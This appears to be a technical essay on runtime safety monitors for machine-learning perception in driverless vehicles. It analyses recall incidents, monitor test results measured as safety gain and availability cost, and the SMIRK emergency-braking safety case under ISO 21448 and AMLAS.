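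The words "and/or" leave it unclear whether perception, planning or both failed in the Bay Area. The cars may not have recognised the cones, or they may have recognised them but driven between them to avoid something else, in which case the planner ranked the two hazards wrongly. The remedy covers both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones and giving a higher priority to avoiding them. Cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, and Waymo has made more remote assistance available for cars that enter one. The second group of incidents came a month after the first, so the earlier measures were probably too specific to the Phoenix closures, although the filing does not say so.

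In the shuttle's table, the response to a doubtful object is to slow down. The flood shows that slowing down is not enough when the hazard lies ahead and the car can still stop. But inside a construction zone, an abrupt stop could put the car in the way of lorries and workers, so driving slowly to a safe place may be better.

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet closed off with cones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator, and first responders put out cones that blocked two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events. It released a software update to all 105 affected vehicles on 15 July.

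Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which could mean a failure to detect it, a failure to respond, or both. NHTSA (2026) summarises it more narrowly as a failure to detect. The hard braking shows that the vehicle eventually responded to something, but the filing doesn't identify whether this was the smoke or an object behind it, and its cause field is empty. One can infer only that an effective response came too late to keep the vehicle out of the scene.

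Remote assistance got this vehicle out, but only one vehicle needed help, so the incident didn't test how remote assistance handles a queue like the one in San Francisco, where many requests had to wait. Before releasing the update, Zoox also strengthened its existing measures for keeping its vehicles away from active fires. The shuttle's operator could do the same by sending the emergency services' fire reports to its vehicles as temporary road closures, which would turn some sudden domain exits into expected ones.

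## Testing the three parts together

A monitor that makes the shuttle discard the object detector's output prevents some errors but also throws away some correct results. Both effects grow with a second and third monitor. To find out whether the combination is worth having, the makers need to run all the parts on the same images and count the errors prevented and the correct results lost.

### Counting gains and costs

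Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Suppose a test has n images. Let e_i be 1 if the object detector gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let m_i be 1 if the monitor rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. In their simplest form, the measures are:

safety gain = (1/n) Σ e_i m_i

residual hazard = (1/n) Σ e_i (1 − m_i)

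availability cost = (1/n) Σ (1 − e_i) m_i

The safety gain is the share of all images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects. The residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts. The availability cost is the share that the detector gets right but the monitor rejects.

Suppose the shuttle's detector fails on 100 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 60 of those and 200 of the other 900. As shares of all 1,000 images, the safety gain is 6 per cent, the residual hazard 4 per cent and the availability cost 20 per cent. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the detector's failure rate, here 10 per cent. The safety gain and the availability cost add up to the share of images rejected, here 26 per cent.

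The general version weights each output by its expected consequences for safety and for the trip, so missing a pedestrian in the road can count for more than missing one on the pavement. The safety gain can then be negative if the response to an alarm is more dangerous than the error. Guerin and colleagues saw this in a test of emergency drone landings, when the monitor rejected a good landing site. An unnecessary stop on a tram line could have the same effect for the shuttle.

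### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues used the simple version to test a domain monitor, a novelty monitor and an error monitor together, on aircraft landing rather than driving. The object detector, a small single-stage network called YOLOv5-n, has to find the runway in an image taken during the approach. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, after removing images from outside the operating domain.

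The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against six limits, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The domain's definition also requires clear daylight, but the monitor doesn't check this because the images have no weather data. The novelty monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor applies box abstraction to features from the detector's last layer before the output.

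The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each. An image counts as a failure if the detector misses the runway or draws a false box, and a correct box needs an IoU of at least 0.7. By this standard, the detector failed on 20.2 per cent of the images. (This figure is slightly too low to fit the reported recall of 78.1 per cent, which implies that the detector missed the runway in 21.9 per cent.)

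The system rejects an image if any active monitor raises an alarm. With all three active, the residual hazard fell from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent, so the monitors stopped almost half the failures. But they also rejected images that the detector had got right, and these made up 31.1 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

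They did not compare the monitors with random rejection. The last two columns of this table add that comparison, calculated from their published results. All figures are percentages.

| Active monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Failures that random rejection would catch | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 19.6 |
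| Novelty | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 19.9 |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| Domain and novelty | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 7.0 | 19.5 |
| Domain and error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| Novelty and error | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors reject 9.7 + 31.1 = 40.8 per cent of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would catch 40.8 per cent of the failures, or 8.2 percentage points. The monitors catch only 1.5 points more than that, so most of the fall in residual hazard comes from accepting fewer images. The error rate among the accepted images is 10.5/59.2, or 17.7 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent without monitors.

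When each monitor is used alone, only the error monitor clearly beats random rejection, catching 4.0 points against 2.1. The domain monitor leads by about half a point and the novelty monitor by less. Neither of these smaller leads is good evidence that the monitor does better than chance, because random rejection would vary by about 0.3 points from one draw to the next even if all the images were independent, and images of the same runway are not independent.

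On these images, adding the novelty monitor to the other two catches another 2.3 percentage points of failures but also rejects another 10.8 points of correct results. The error rate among accepted images barely changes, from 17.6 to 17.7 per cent, so the extra rejections did not make the accepted output more reliable.

The combined gains nearly match the sum of the separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. However, unrelated random alarms would also add up like this, because they would seldom fall on the same image. Three random monitors with the same rejection rates would together catch about 8.6 points. Adding a complementary monitor should also make the accepted images more reliable, but only the error monitor clearly did this.

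The availability lost to the domain monitor is partly justified, because the monitor's job is to enforce the flight limits whether or not the detector works beyond them. Some of the images it rejects, such as those from the shuttle's clear night, should never have been used by the system. The test set also contains far more of these images than a normal approach should. However, the detector failed on 22.4 per cent of the images outside the limits and 19.6 per cent of those inside, so the limits are a poor guide to where it fails.

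### Blur, fog and noise

The ranking reverses when the images are damaged. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not respond and they tested only the other two. Some of the results, again in per cent of all images:

| Corruption | Detector fails | Novelty monitor rejects | Failures it catches | Error monitor rejects | Failures it catches |
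|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24.2 | 40.0 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Strong fog | 29.3 | 94.7 | 28.1 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| Mild defocus blur | 24.6 | 34.0 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 5.5 |
| Strong defocus blur | 61.6 | 100 | 61.6 | 28.4 | 13.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Mild noise | 31.9 | 99.8 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 3.9 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 100 | 81.6 | 13.2 | 4.7 |

The novelty monitor catches every failure under strong noise and strong defocus blur, but only because it rejects every image. Under mild noise, it rejects almost every image, although the detector is right on about two thirds of them. It does not beat random rejection by more than about one point on any of the fifteen corrupted sets. It can detect that the camera's images have changed, but it cannot predict which of the changed images the detector will get wrong.

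The novelty monitor is still useful when damaged images are mixed with normal ones. If a tenth of the images had strong noise and the rest were like the original test set, the monitor would reject 27 per cent of all images and catch 11.9 points of failures, compared with 7.2 for random rejection. The earlier comparison with chance did not measure this benefit because none of the original images were damaged.

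The monitor largely fails to detect medium frosted blur. The detector's failures almost double, but the monitor rejects about as many images as before and catches only 16 per cent of the failures. This blur probably distorts shapes without much changing the four properties that the monitor measures. Condensation or fine scratches on the lens cover could have a similar effect on the shuttle, so its makers should not rely on a few image statistics to find every lens problem.

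The error monitor beats chance in fog and in brightened images, but does worse than chance at every level of noise. Under strong noise, it rejects 13.2 per cent of the images. Rejecting that many at random would catch failures amounting to 10.8 per cent of all images, but the monitor catches only 4.7 per cent. This is probably because, like other methods that score boxes, it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box, so it accepts the image. Its alarms would then come mainly from images in which the detector has found something.

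The two tests suggest that the shuttle should use the novelty monitor to recognise a changed camera image and respond in ways that can last for minutes, such as driving more slowly or cleaning the lens. The error monitor is better suited to flagging single doubtful outputs while the images look normal. But it caught only a fifth of the failures in the original test, so the planner can't treat the absence of a warning as confirmation that the street is clear.

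### The nearest test on road images

A road version of this experiment would need to run all three monitors on the same street images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* comes closest. It reports the same three measures for a larger detector, YOLOv5x6, on BDD100K, and includes a monitor that raises alarms at random. But it tests one monitor at a time and assumes that a domain monitor already works. To simulate that monitor, the researchers used the dataset's labels and image measurements to remove images outside the domain, which left 87 per cent of the 2,626 images.

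The paper's own monitor learns which combinations of weather, scene, time of day and image quality are associated with missed objects. It had a safety gain of 1.8 per cent and an availability cost of 1.4 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent and 23.6 per cent for the random monitor. Its availability cost was lower mostly because it seldom raises an alarm.

The figures are too inconsistent to support a finer ranking. Every monitor was tested with the same detector and images, so the safety gain and the residual hazard should add up to the same failure rate each time, but the totals range from 39.6 to 47.5 per cent. The random monitor also beats chance by more than a small amount, which should not happen. It rejected 43.8 per cent of the images, so it should have removed about 17 percentage points from the failure rate, not 20.

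In another count, the researchers included only dangerous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. These occurred in about half a per cent of the images, or roughly a dozen. The researchers' monitor caught none of them. A neural network caught about 11 of 13, but it rejected 77 per cent of all images, and rejecting the same share at random would have caught 10.

The lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues looks better when one converts its results to the same measures. When set to detect 50 per cent of errors, it has a safety gain of 7.6 per cent and an availability cost of 20.3 per cent. Rejecting frames at random at the same rate would give a safety gain of 4.3 per cent. The monitor reduces the error rate among accepted frames from 15.3 to 10.6 per cent, a larger improvement than all three runway monitors achieved together. This is only one error monitor on one dataset,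 but it shows that a monitor can beat chance by a useful margin on road data.

### Which check runs first

Dario and colleagues put the domain check first, the novelty check second and the error monitor third, so the first two can reject an image before the object detector processes it. They put the domain check before the novelty check because they treat the training distribution as part of the domain.

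If any alarm leads to rejection and the thresholds stay the same, the order of the monitors cannot change which images the system rejects, so all the totals in the first table would be the same in reverse. The order does change how much of the safety gain is attributed to each monitor. In the original order, the domain monitor contributes 4.6 points, the novelty monitor 2.8 and the error monitor 2.3. In reverse, the error monitor contributes 4.0, the novelty monitor 3.1 and the domain monitor 2.6. A developer deciding which monitor to drop should therefore compare the full system with and without each one.

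The shuttle should still run the object detector after an early alarm. When it enters fog, it has to avoid people while it slows down and looks for a place to stop, and a detector that finds half of them is better than none. The domain and novelty checks can run before the detector or alongside it, but their alarms should change how the planner uses the detector's boxes. The order of the checks can also determine which alarm is listed as the main cause in the operator's log. If fog triggers all three monitors, listing the domain alarm first saves an engineer from looking for a fault in the network.

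### When one fault affects every part

Adding monitors helps less when they fail for the same reason as the object detector. A smear on the shuttle's lens can hide a pedestrian from the detector. The novelty monitor receives the same image and may accept it, as it accepted most of the images with medium frosted blur. If the domain monitor estimates visibility from that camera too, it may also miss the problem.

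Suppose tests in rain and fog show that the novelty and domain monitors each overlook 20 per cent of the cases in which the detector misses a person. If the monitors fail independently, both overlook 4 per cent of these cases. Now suppose that on the road, a smeared lens causes a tenth of the detector's misses, and both monitors overlook the same 90 per cent of those. If the other misses match the tests, the share that both overlook is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 90, or 12.6 per cent, more than three times the 4 per cent estimated from the tests.

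In some of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed in its Tesla investigation, FSD's detection of the vehicle ahead and its visibility warning both failed. Both depend on the same cameras, but NHTSA has not established why they failed. In its July letter, NHTSA asks how the system identifies something that obscures the view, for example by using confidence scores or monitoring the sensors' status. The answer matters because an alarm based on the detector's confidence scores can fail together with the detector.

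A detector and an error monitor trained on the same recordings can also share the gaps in that data, as the networks in an ensemble can. A power fault or an overloaded processor can stop everything at once.

The shuttle's makers can reduce the overlap by giving at least one check its own source of information, such as a lidar path that doesn't pass through the main detector, or a rain sensor with its own power supply. They should also cause shared faults on purpose while all the parts are running, for example by smearing the lens, disconnecting a sensor or delaying the camera images, and count how often the detector fails and no alarm sounds.

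### From single images to braking

A monitor that does well on single images can still do badly in a moving car. Guerin and colleagues tested one in the driving simulator CARLA, in a scenario where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars as the simulated car drives along a city street. The emergency brake is meant to stop the car when a detected pedestrian's bounding box overlaps a danger zone ahead. The monitor also stops the car if it detects low contrast or boxes that appear implausibly from one frame to the next.

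The monitor was tested in 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare, rain and missing pixels. Counted frame by frame, it had a safety gain of 18.7 per cent, a residual hazard of 6.0 per cent and a modest availability cost of 6.5 per cent. It caught about three quarters of the detector's errors.

Counting accidents instead gave a much worse result. Without the monitor, eight simulations, about 15 per cent, ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these collisions, but the loss of availability rose to 80 per cent because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

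The simulation exaggerates the disruption from false alarms, since a real shuttle could slow down first and drive on after one. It also lets the car stop instantly, which makes a late alarm look more useful than it would be on a road. Even without these distortions, catching three quarters of the bad frames wouldn't prevent three quarters of the accidents, because many bad frames pose no danger and the monitor may accept the critical ones.

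The shuttle's makers therefore need both kinds of test. Testing the parts separately shows where a problem lies, and testing the whole shuttle in simulation and on a closed track shows whether alarms reduce collisions. Guerin and colleagues add that a result holds only for the detector and operating domain tested. The makers have to repeat the combined test after retraining the detector, even if they haven't changed the monitors.

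### Sharing one processor

The parts also have to share computing time. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) studies an object detector and a novelty detector that share the graphics processor of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small onboard computer. The processor runs one network at a time, and the system discards the work of any network that hasn't finished by the deadline.

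They used simulated city images with drawn-on rain and trained the networks on images with little or no rain. The car brakes if the object detector finds an obstacle or the novelty detector raises an alarm. They scored each design by its risk:

risk = 3 × P(no braking, obstacle ahead) + 1 × P(braking, clear road)

The weights reflect the view that hitting something ahead is worse than being hit from behind. Larger input images help the object detector find obstacles but take longer to process, so beyond a certain size, missed deadlines raise the risk again.

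With a deadline of 250 milliseconds, the best design without a novelty detector had a risk of 0.634. The best design with one had a risk of 0.210 and used the same share of the processor's time. To make room for the novelty detector, the object detector's input had to shrink from 192 by 192 pixels to 160 by 160. The 42.3 per cent reduction reported in the abstract is the difference between the two risk scores in percentage points. Relative to the design without a novelty detector, the risk fell by about 67 per cent.

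The winning novelty detector used only the encoder half of an autoencoder. Versions that also reconstructed the image missed too many deadlines. Yuhas and Easwaran ran the novelty detector first, because the object detector would otherwise have occupied the processor for nearly the whole interval. They found no design that met their limits with a 200-millisecond deadline. A 333-millisecond deadline did not lower the risk further, because by then the main constraint was the networks' accuracy.

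This is good evidence that developers should choose the sizes and thresholds of both networks together, but weaker evidence of how much doing so would reduce risk. Four fifths of the images in the dataset had enough rain to count as novel, a far higher share than the shuttle would encounter. More than half of the remaining risk came from needless braking, so the best design would brake on a clear road in at least a tenth of all images. The risk model also assumes that the networks make independent mistakes when both finish in time, but a smeared lens would make both more likely to fail on the same image.

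A newer computer would allow larger networks, but the shuttle's makers would face the same choice. At ten images per second, all the parts together have 100 milliseconds per image. Suppose the object detector takes 70 milliseconds, the novelty detector 20, an error monitor 1 and a network that estimates visibility 25. The total is 116 milliseconds, so they can't all run on every image. Visibility changes slowly, so the makers could run that network once a second and spread its work over three images.

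Error monitors that reuse the object detector's features need little computation by comparison. Keser and Knoll report that theirs runs in under a millisecond and has 1.8 million adjustable weights, against 11.2 million for two earlier monitors. The makers should measure all these times on the shuttle's own computer in a crowded street, with every part running. Removing duplicate boxes takes longer when the detector finds more objects, so this step is most likely to miss its deadline when many people are around.

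## Judging the whole: a worked safety case

Tests like these produce error rates, but someone must still decide whether the rates are low enough for the shuttle to carry passengers. Developers usually use a safety case to argue that they are. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. Someone must approve it before the system enters service, and the developer must keep it up to date afterwards. An assessor, who may work for a regulator, a customer or the developer, checks the case for gaps.

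### What an assessor looks for

For each part of the vision system, the assessor needs a requirement traced to a hazard, evidence that the part meets the requirement, and a plan for when the part stops meeting it.

For the shuttle's domain detector, the hazard is that the shuttle enters fog too fast to stop within the distance at which its camera can still detect people. The requirement could be that an alarm sounds before visibility falls below 110 metres in at least 99 per cent of fog episodes. An assessor needs to know the hazard to judge whether 99 per cent is strict enough. As evidence, the makers could show about 300 separate fog episodes without a late alarm, with visibility measured by a trusted instrument. The plan covers what the shuttle does after an alarm and what the operator does if the visibility estimates start to drift, such as suspending the service on misty mornings.

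The safety case has to link each learned component to hazards by considering the whole vehicle. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers start from the system's safety requirements, analyse how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, and then set requirements for that component. In service, the system should log any violation of the requirements, because it can invalidate the safety case.

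### What the standards require

The car standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a software bug. But an object detector can miss a pedestrian while every chip and line of code works as designed. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448; ISO, 2022) covers hazards of this kind, which arise because the specification is incomplete or the technology is not capable enough. A "triggering condition" is whatever exposes the weakness on the road. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway.

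ISO 21448 has separate clauses on verifying the sensing, evaluating known scenarios, evaluating the remaining risk from unknown ones, and observing the system in operation. It also separates the acceptance criterion, which is how much risk is tolerable, from the validation target, which is the test result that would show the criterion is met. Suppose the shuttle's makers set a criterion of at most one needless emergency stop per 10,000 kilometres. For 95 per cent confidence that the shuttle meets it, the target would be about 30,000 kilometres without any such stop.

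A newer document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), applies to safety-related vehicle systems that use AI. ISO says it focuses on machine learning but not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A summary by the safety company UL gives the example of a training set that lacks a certain kind of animal. When one appears on the road, the network may miss it or misclassify it. The animal is the triggering condition, and the gap in the data specification is the underlying weakness. The same analysis would apply to the overturned trailer.

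UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, also centres on a safety case and leaves the design to the developer. None of these three standards requires separate object, novelty and domain detectors, and a developer who has all three still has to show that they are good enough.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and listed a second edition of ISO 21448 as a working draft in July. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remains current until the new one replaces it.

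### How the SMIRK emergency brake works

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the machine-learning component of an automatic emergency braking system. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on country roads, and a human driver does everything else, which makes it a Level 1 system. It runs only in a driving simulator. The code, data and safety case are public, so outsiders can check the argument against the results.

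The group deliberately limited the operating domain to single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small single-stage object detector trained to find only pedestrians. At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, so most of the requirements concern pedestrians within 80 metres.

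If YOLOv5s finds a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks the part of the image inside the bounding box for novelty and raises an alarm if its reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. Rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying. If the object passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

In SMIRK, a novelty alarm prevents braking and leaves the decision to the driver, whereas the shuttle slows down for a doubtful object in its path. An assessor has to know which response an alarm triggers before judging whether a false alarm is merely annoying or could kill someone.

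### Following one hazard to its test result

The group's hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the group calls ghost braking. This too can be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it.

The system requirement requires SMIRK to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements for the learned component. To meet the "if", it must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision within four seconds, and to meet the "only if", it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

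The second requirement covers only part of the hazard. SMIRK could brake for a life-size cardboard figure of a man in a suit without violating it, because the figure resembles the training data. A separate performance requirement covers such cases in principle by limiting all false detections within 80 metres to 0.1 per cent of images, but the tests included no cardboard figures.

The group used five simple shapes as the objects that SMIRK must not brake for. Cylinders appeared in the development data, spheres and cones in the first test, and cubes and pyramids in the final one. The group also used different people in each dataset. The final test included a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, none of whom appeared in the training data for YOLOv5s.

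The developers had chosen a confidence threshold of 0.448, which kept false detections at 0.1 per cent on their validation images. The final test gave these results:

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5s alone | With the novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
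| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

YOLOv5s alone makes too many false detections to meet the requirement, but adding the novelty detector brings them well below the limit. The novelty detector rejected every cube and pyramid that YOLOv5s had mistaken for a pedestrian. The remaining 23 false detections were boxes around real pedestrians that did not match the true outline closely enough, so braking for them would have been right.

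The figure of 0.21 per cent overstates how well YOLOv5s rejects shapes, because it divides 330 false detections by 158,066 images, nearly all of which show a pedestrian. Subtracting the published results for pedestrians leaves 306 false detections in the 708 images from runs with a cube or pyramid. YOLOv5s therefore mistook the shape for a pedestrian in about 43 per cent of those images. (Borg and colleagues attribute roughly half of the 330 to children, but that split fits their results for all distances, not those within 80 metres.) The limit of 0.1 per cent is also measured over all the images, so YOLOv5s could have met it while mistaking a shape for a pedestrian in almost a fifth of the images from runs with a shape.

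This calculation strengthens the case for the novelty detector, which reduced the 306 errors to zero. It also shows that SMIRK depends heavily on the detector, and that a limit per image means little unless the developer states what the images contain.

The group then tested the whole braking system in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. They chose these from 2,754 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a running child or a distant cone, occurred at least once. They also repeated each scenario with random changes of up to 10 per cent. SMIRK never braked for a shape in 26 runs. Even if those runs were all independent, the true rate of ghost braking for such shapes could still be as high as about 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

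SMIRK began to brake at the first possible image in all 25 original scenarios with a pedestrian, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second when a pedestrian ran towards it from 20 metres away, and it hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. Both scenarios count as passed because the test only required SMIRK to start braking, so an assessor should check what the test required as well as whether SMIRK passed.

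### Whom the novelty detector rejects

The table also shows that adding the novelty detector to prevent ghost braking raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The average miss rate of 3.2 per cent is still within the 7 per cent limit, but the extra misses are very unevenly distributed.

Of the 2,762 pedestrians that the novelty detector wrongly rejected, 2,546 are in the results for men, and the only man in the final test is the road worker. He appears in about a third of the images, so with this many rejections SMIRK missed him in more than 8 per cent of the images that show him within 50 metres, which is above its limit. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, because YOLOv5s had trouble detecting children at long range, but they did not do so for the worker.

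The novelty detector was working properly. The training data contained two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, and the man's work clothes probably looked different enough to count as novel. But he is inside the operating domain, and an emergency brake on a country road should protect people like him. This is the most dangerous form of Guérin and colleagues' distinction between novel inputs and wrong outputs, because the system discards a correct detection and then does not brake.

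Counting single images may understate the problem, because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". One rejection rules out braking for that object for the rest of the encounter. However, SMIRK braked immediately in all four original scenarios with the worker. Four runs are too few to settle the question, but the makers could do so by running a few hundred more in the simulator.

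In the last row of the table, the requirement as written allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3 per cent. The measured rate of 2.3 per cent therefore passes the test but fails the requirement. YOLOv5s alone, at 0.13 per cent, would have met both.

### How AMLAS organises the evidence

Borg and colleagues built their case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It divides the work into six stages, each ending in an argument supported by documents, and a full case has 34 of these documents.

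| AMLAS stage | What the developer has to argue | SMIRK's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The learned component has the right safety duties | Hazard analysis, system description, operating domain |
| 2. Requirements | Its detailed requirements follow from those duties | Limits on errors, reviewed in a formal inspection |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Generation scripts and automatic checks |
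| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | Development log and first test |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on unseen data | Final test by engineers who did not develop it |
| 6. Deployment | The component works inside the whole system | Simulated scenarios and a log of known errors |

Because the stages follow this order, an assessor can trace ghost braking from the hazard analysis in stage 1 to the false-detection limit in stage 2, the shapes in stage 3, the threshold in stage 4, the figure of 0.015 per cent in stage 5 and the scenarios with shapes in stage 6. If a link is missing, the assessor knows which stage to check.

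AMLAS does not guarantee that the documents are correct. SMIRK's case includes every document the method requires, but it still contains the two different limits for missed sequences. Engineers can use AMLAS to organise evidence for any learned component, but it doesn't determine which components a car needs or how many errors are acceptable. Its requirement for independent testing is also limited in scope. Engineers from Infotiv, who had no part in developing the model, led the model's final test, but the people who judged whether the whole system met its two main requirements came from the organisations that had developed the model.

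### Lessons from building the case

Borg and colleagues found it easy to produce pedestrians in a simulator but hard to produce convincing examples of everything else. Nothing appears on their simulated road unless a script puts it there, and the background hardly changes apart from drifting clouds. Only about 2 per cent of the development images had no pedestrian, and most of those were empty. The few images with cylinders were essential, because without them YOLOv5s could not tell people from shapes.

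A recording of a real country road would contain signposts, tree stumps, scarecrows and shadows without anyone having to specify them. SMIRK's rejection of cubes and pyramids in front of a green field is therefore weak evidence that it would reject these things too. The group considers it an open question how developers should specify such negative examples for simulated data.

The project team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what the detection measures meant. A box around part of a real person counts as a false positive if its IoU is below 0.5. In one case, the ground-truth box was far too large, probably because of a single pixel below the pedestrian's arm, so a sensible prediction had an IoU of only 0.3. The team now uses "false positive" only for the model's boxes and "ghost braking" for what the car does. Without this distinction, an assessor might mistake 330 false positives for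 330 dangerous stops.

Choosing which trained model to keep requires a formula that reduces each model's performance to one number. By default, YOLOv5 gives 10 per cent of the weight to average precision at an IoU of 0.5 and the rest to its mean over stricter IoU values. Borg and colleagues used only average precision at 0.5 because it is easier to interpret. That is reasonable for a braking system, where detecting a person matters more than outlining them perfectly.

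But any such number hides trade-offs. When the novelty detector raised the misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, average precision fell only from 0.995 to 0.988. A team that chose between versions by average precision would hardly notice the fourteenfold increase, let alone that most of the added misses were of one road worker. Borg and colleagues suggest that developers could build fairness or other qualities into the formula, and stress that the whole team has to agree on the priorities. The shuttle's makers could instead set a minimum score for each group of people and compare average scores only among the models that meet every minimum.

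### From the simulator to a road

In the simulator, the safety case shows that the novelty detector can correct a specific weakness in YOLOv5s. It also shows that the parts run fast enough together, with the slowest result taking 51.6 of the 100 milliseconds available at ten images per second, and that an outsider can trace each claim to its evidence. It doesn't show that SMIRK meets all its requirements as written, or that it would be safe in a car.

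The project page *SMIRK*, from RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the software, forbids any use in real vehicles. It also states that the project assumes compliance with ISO 26262 without demonstrating it, and provides no assurance for outside software tools. A road version would need demonstrated compliance, assurance for those tools, recordings of real roads with real objects to reject, and realistic radar data. The simulator gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the radar would tell real objects apart.

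Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the stages on data and deployment to change the most. The limits set in those requirements may need more scrutiny than this suggests. A braking system that is allowed to miss 7 per cent of nearby pedestrians is tolerable only if an attentive driver avoids most of the people it misses, and the driverless shuttle has no one to do this.

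The largest gap is that no component of SMIRK detects when the car has left its operating domain. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, and this version showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But the shapes, like the sofa in the shuttle's image, were too small to change the average error much. Borg and colleagues therefore gave the autoencoder only the contents of the pedestrian's box, which solved the ghost braking but lost the warning about fog. They could have kept that warning by adding a second novelty detector for the whole image or a separate visibility check.

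Several claims in the case consequently hold only because the simulator never breaks the rules of the domain:

- The rule that a rejected object stays rejected depends on there being only one object in view. With two people at the roadside, SMIRK would also have to keep track of which one it had rejected.
- The time to collision assumes constant motion, so the calculation does not cover a child who stops and turns back.
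- The error rates apply to clear daylight and clean sensors. The final test gives no evidence about dusk, rain or a smeared lens.
- The requirements cover only upright pedestrians. Someone who has fallen in the road is outside them.

The novelty detector cannot make up for this. It checks only the boxes that YOLOv5s has drawn, and its alarms prevent braking. SMIRK also switches it off for objects closer than 10 metres, because the reconstruction error at that range did not separate people from shapes. If an object first appears within 10 metres, only YOLOv5s and the plausibility rules determine whether the car makes an emergency stop.

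Later standards are directly relevant to these gaps. SMIRK followed the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448. The 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of automation and added the clause on the operation phase. In SMIRK's safety case, the argument that the requirements will continue to hold relies on the novelty detector and a log of known errors. Under the 2022 edition, a road version would also need a process for collecting field incidents and acting on them. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a framework, which SMIRK had to take from AMLAS, for arguing about the data and the learned component within a car's overall safety case.

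*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the hazard that SMIRK leaves out. Its example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. If the perception software misclassifies the car as inside the feature's operating domain, the feature may switch on where the driver still needs to steer.

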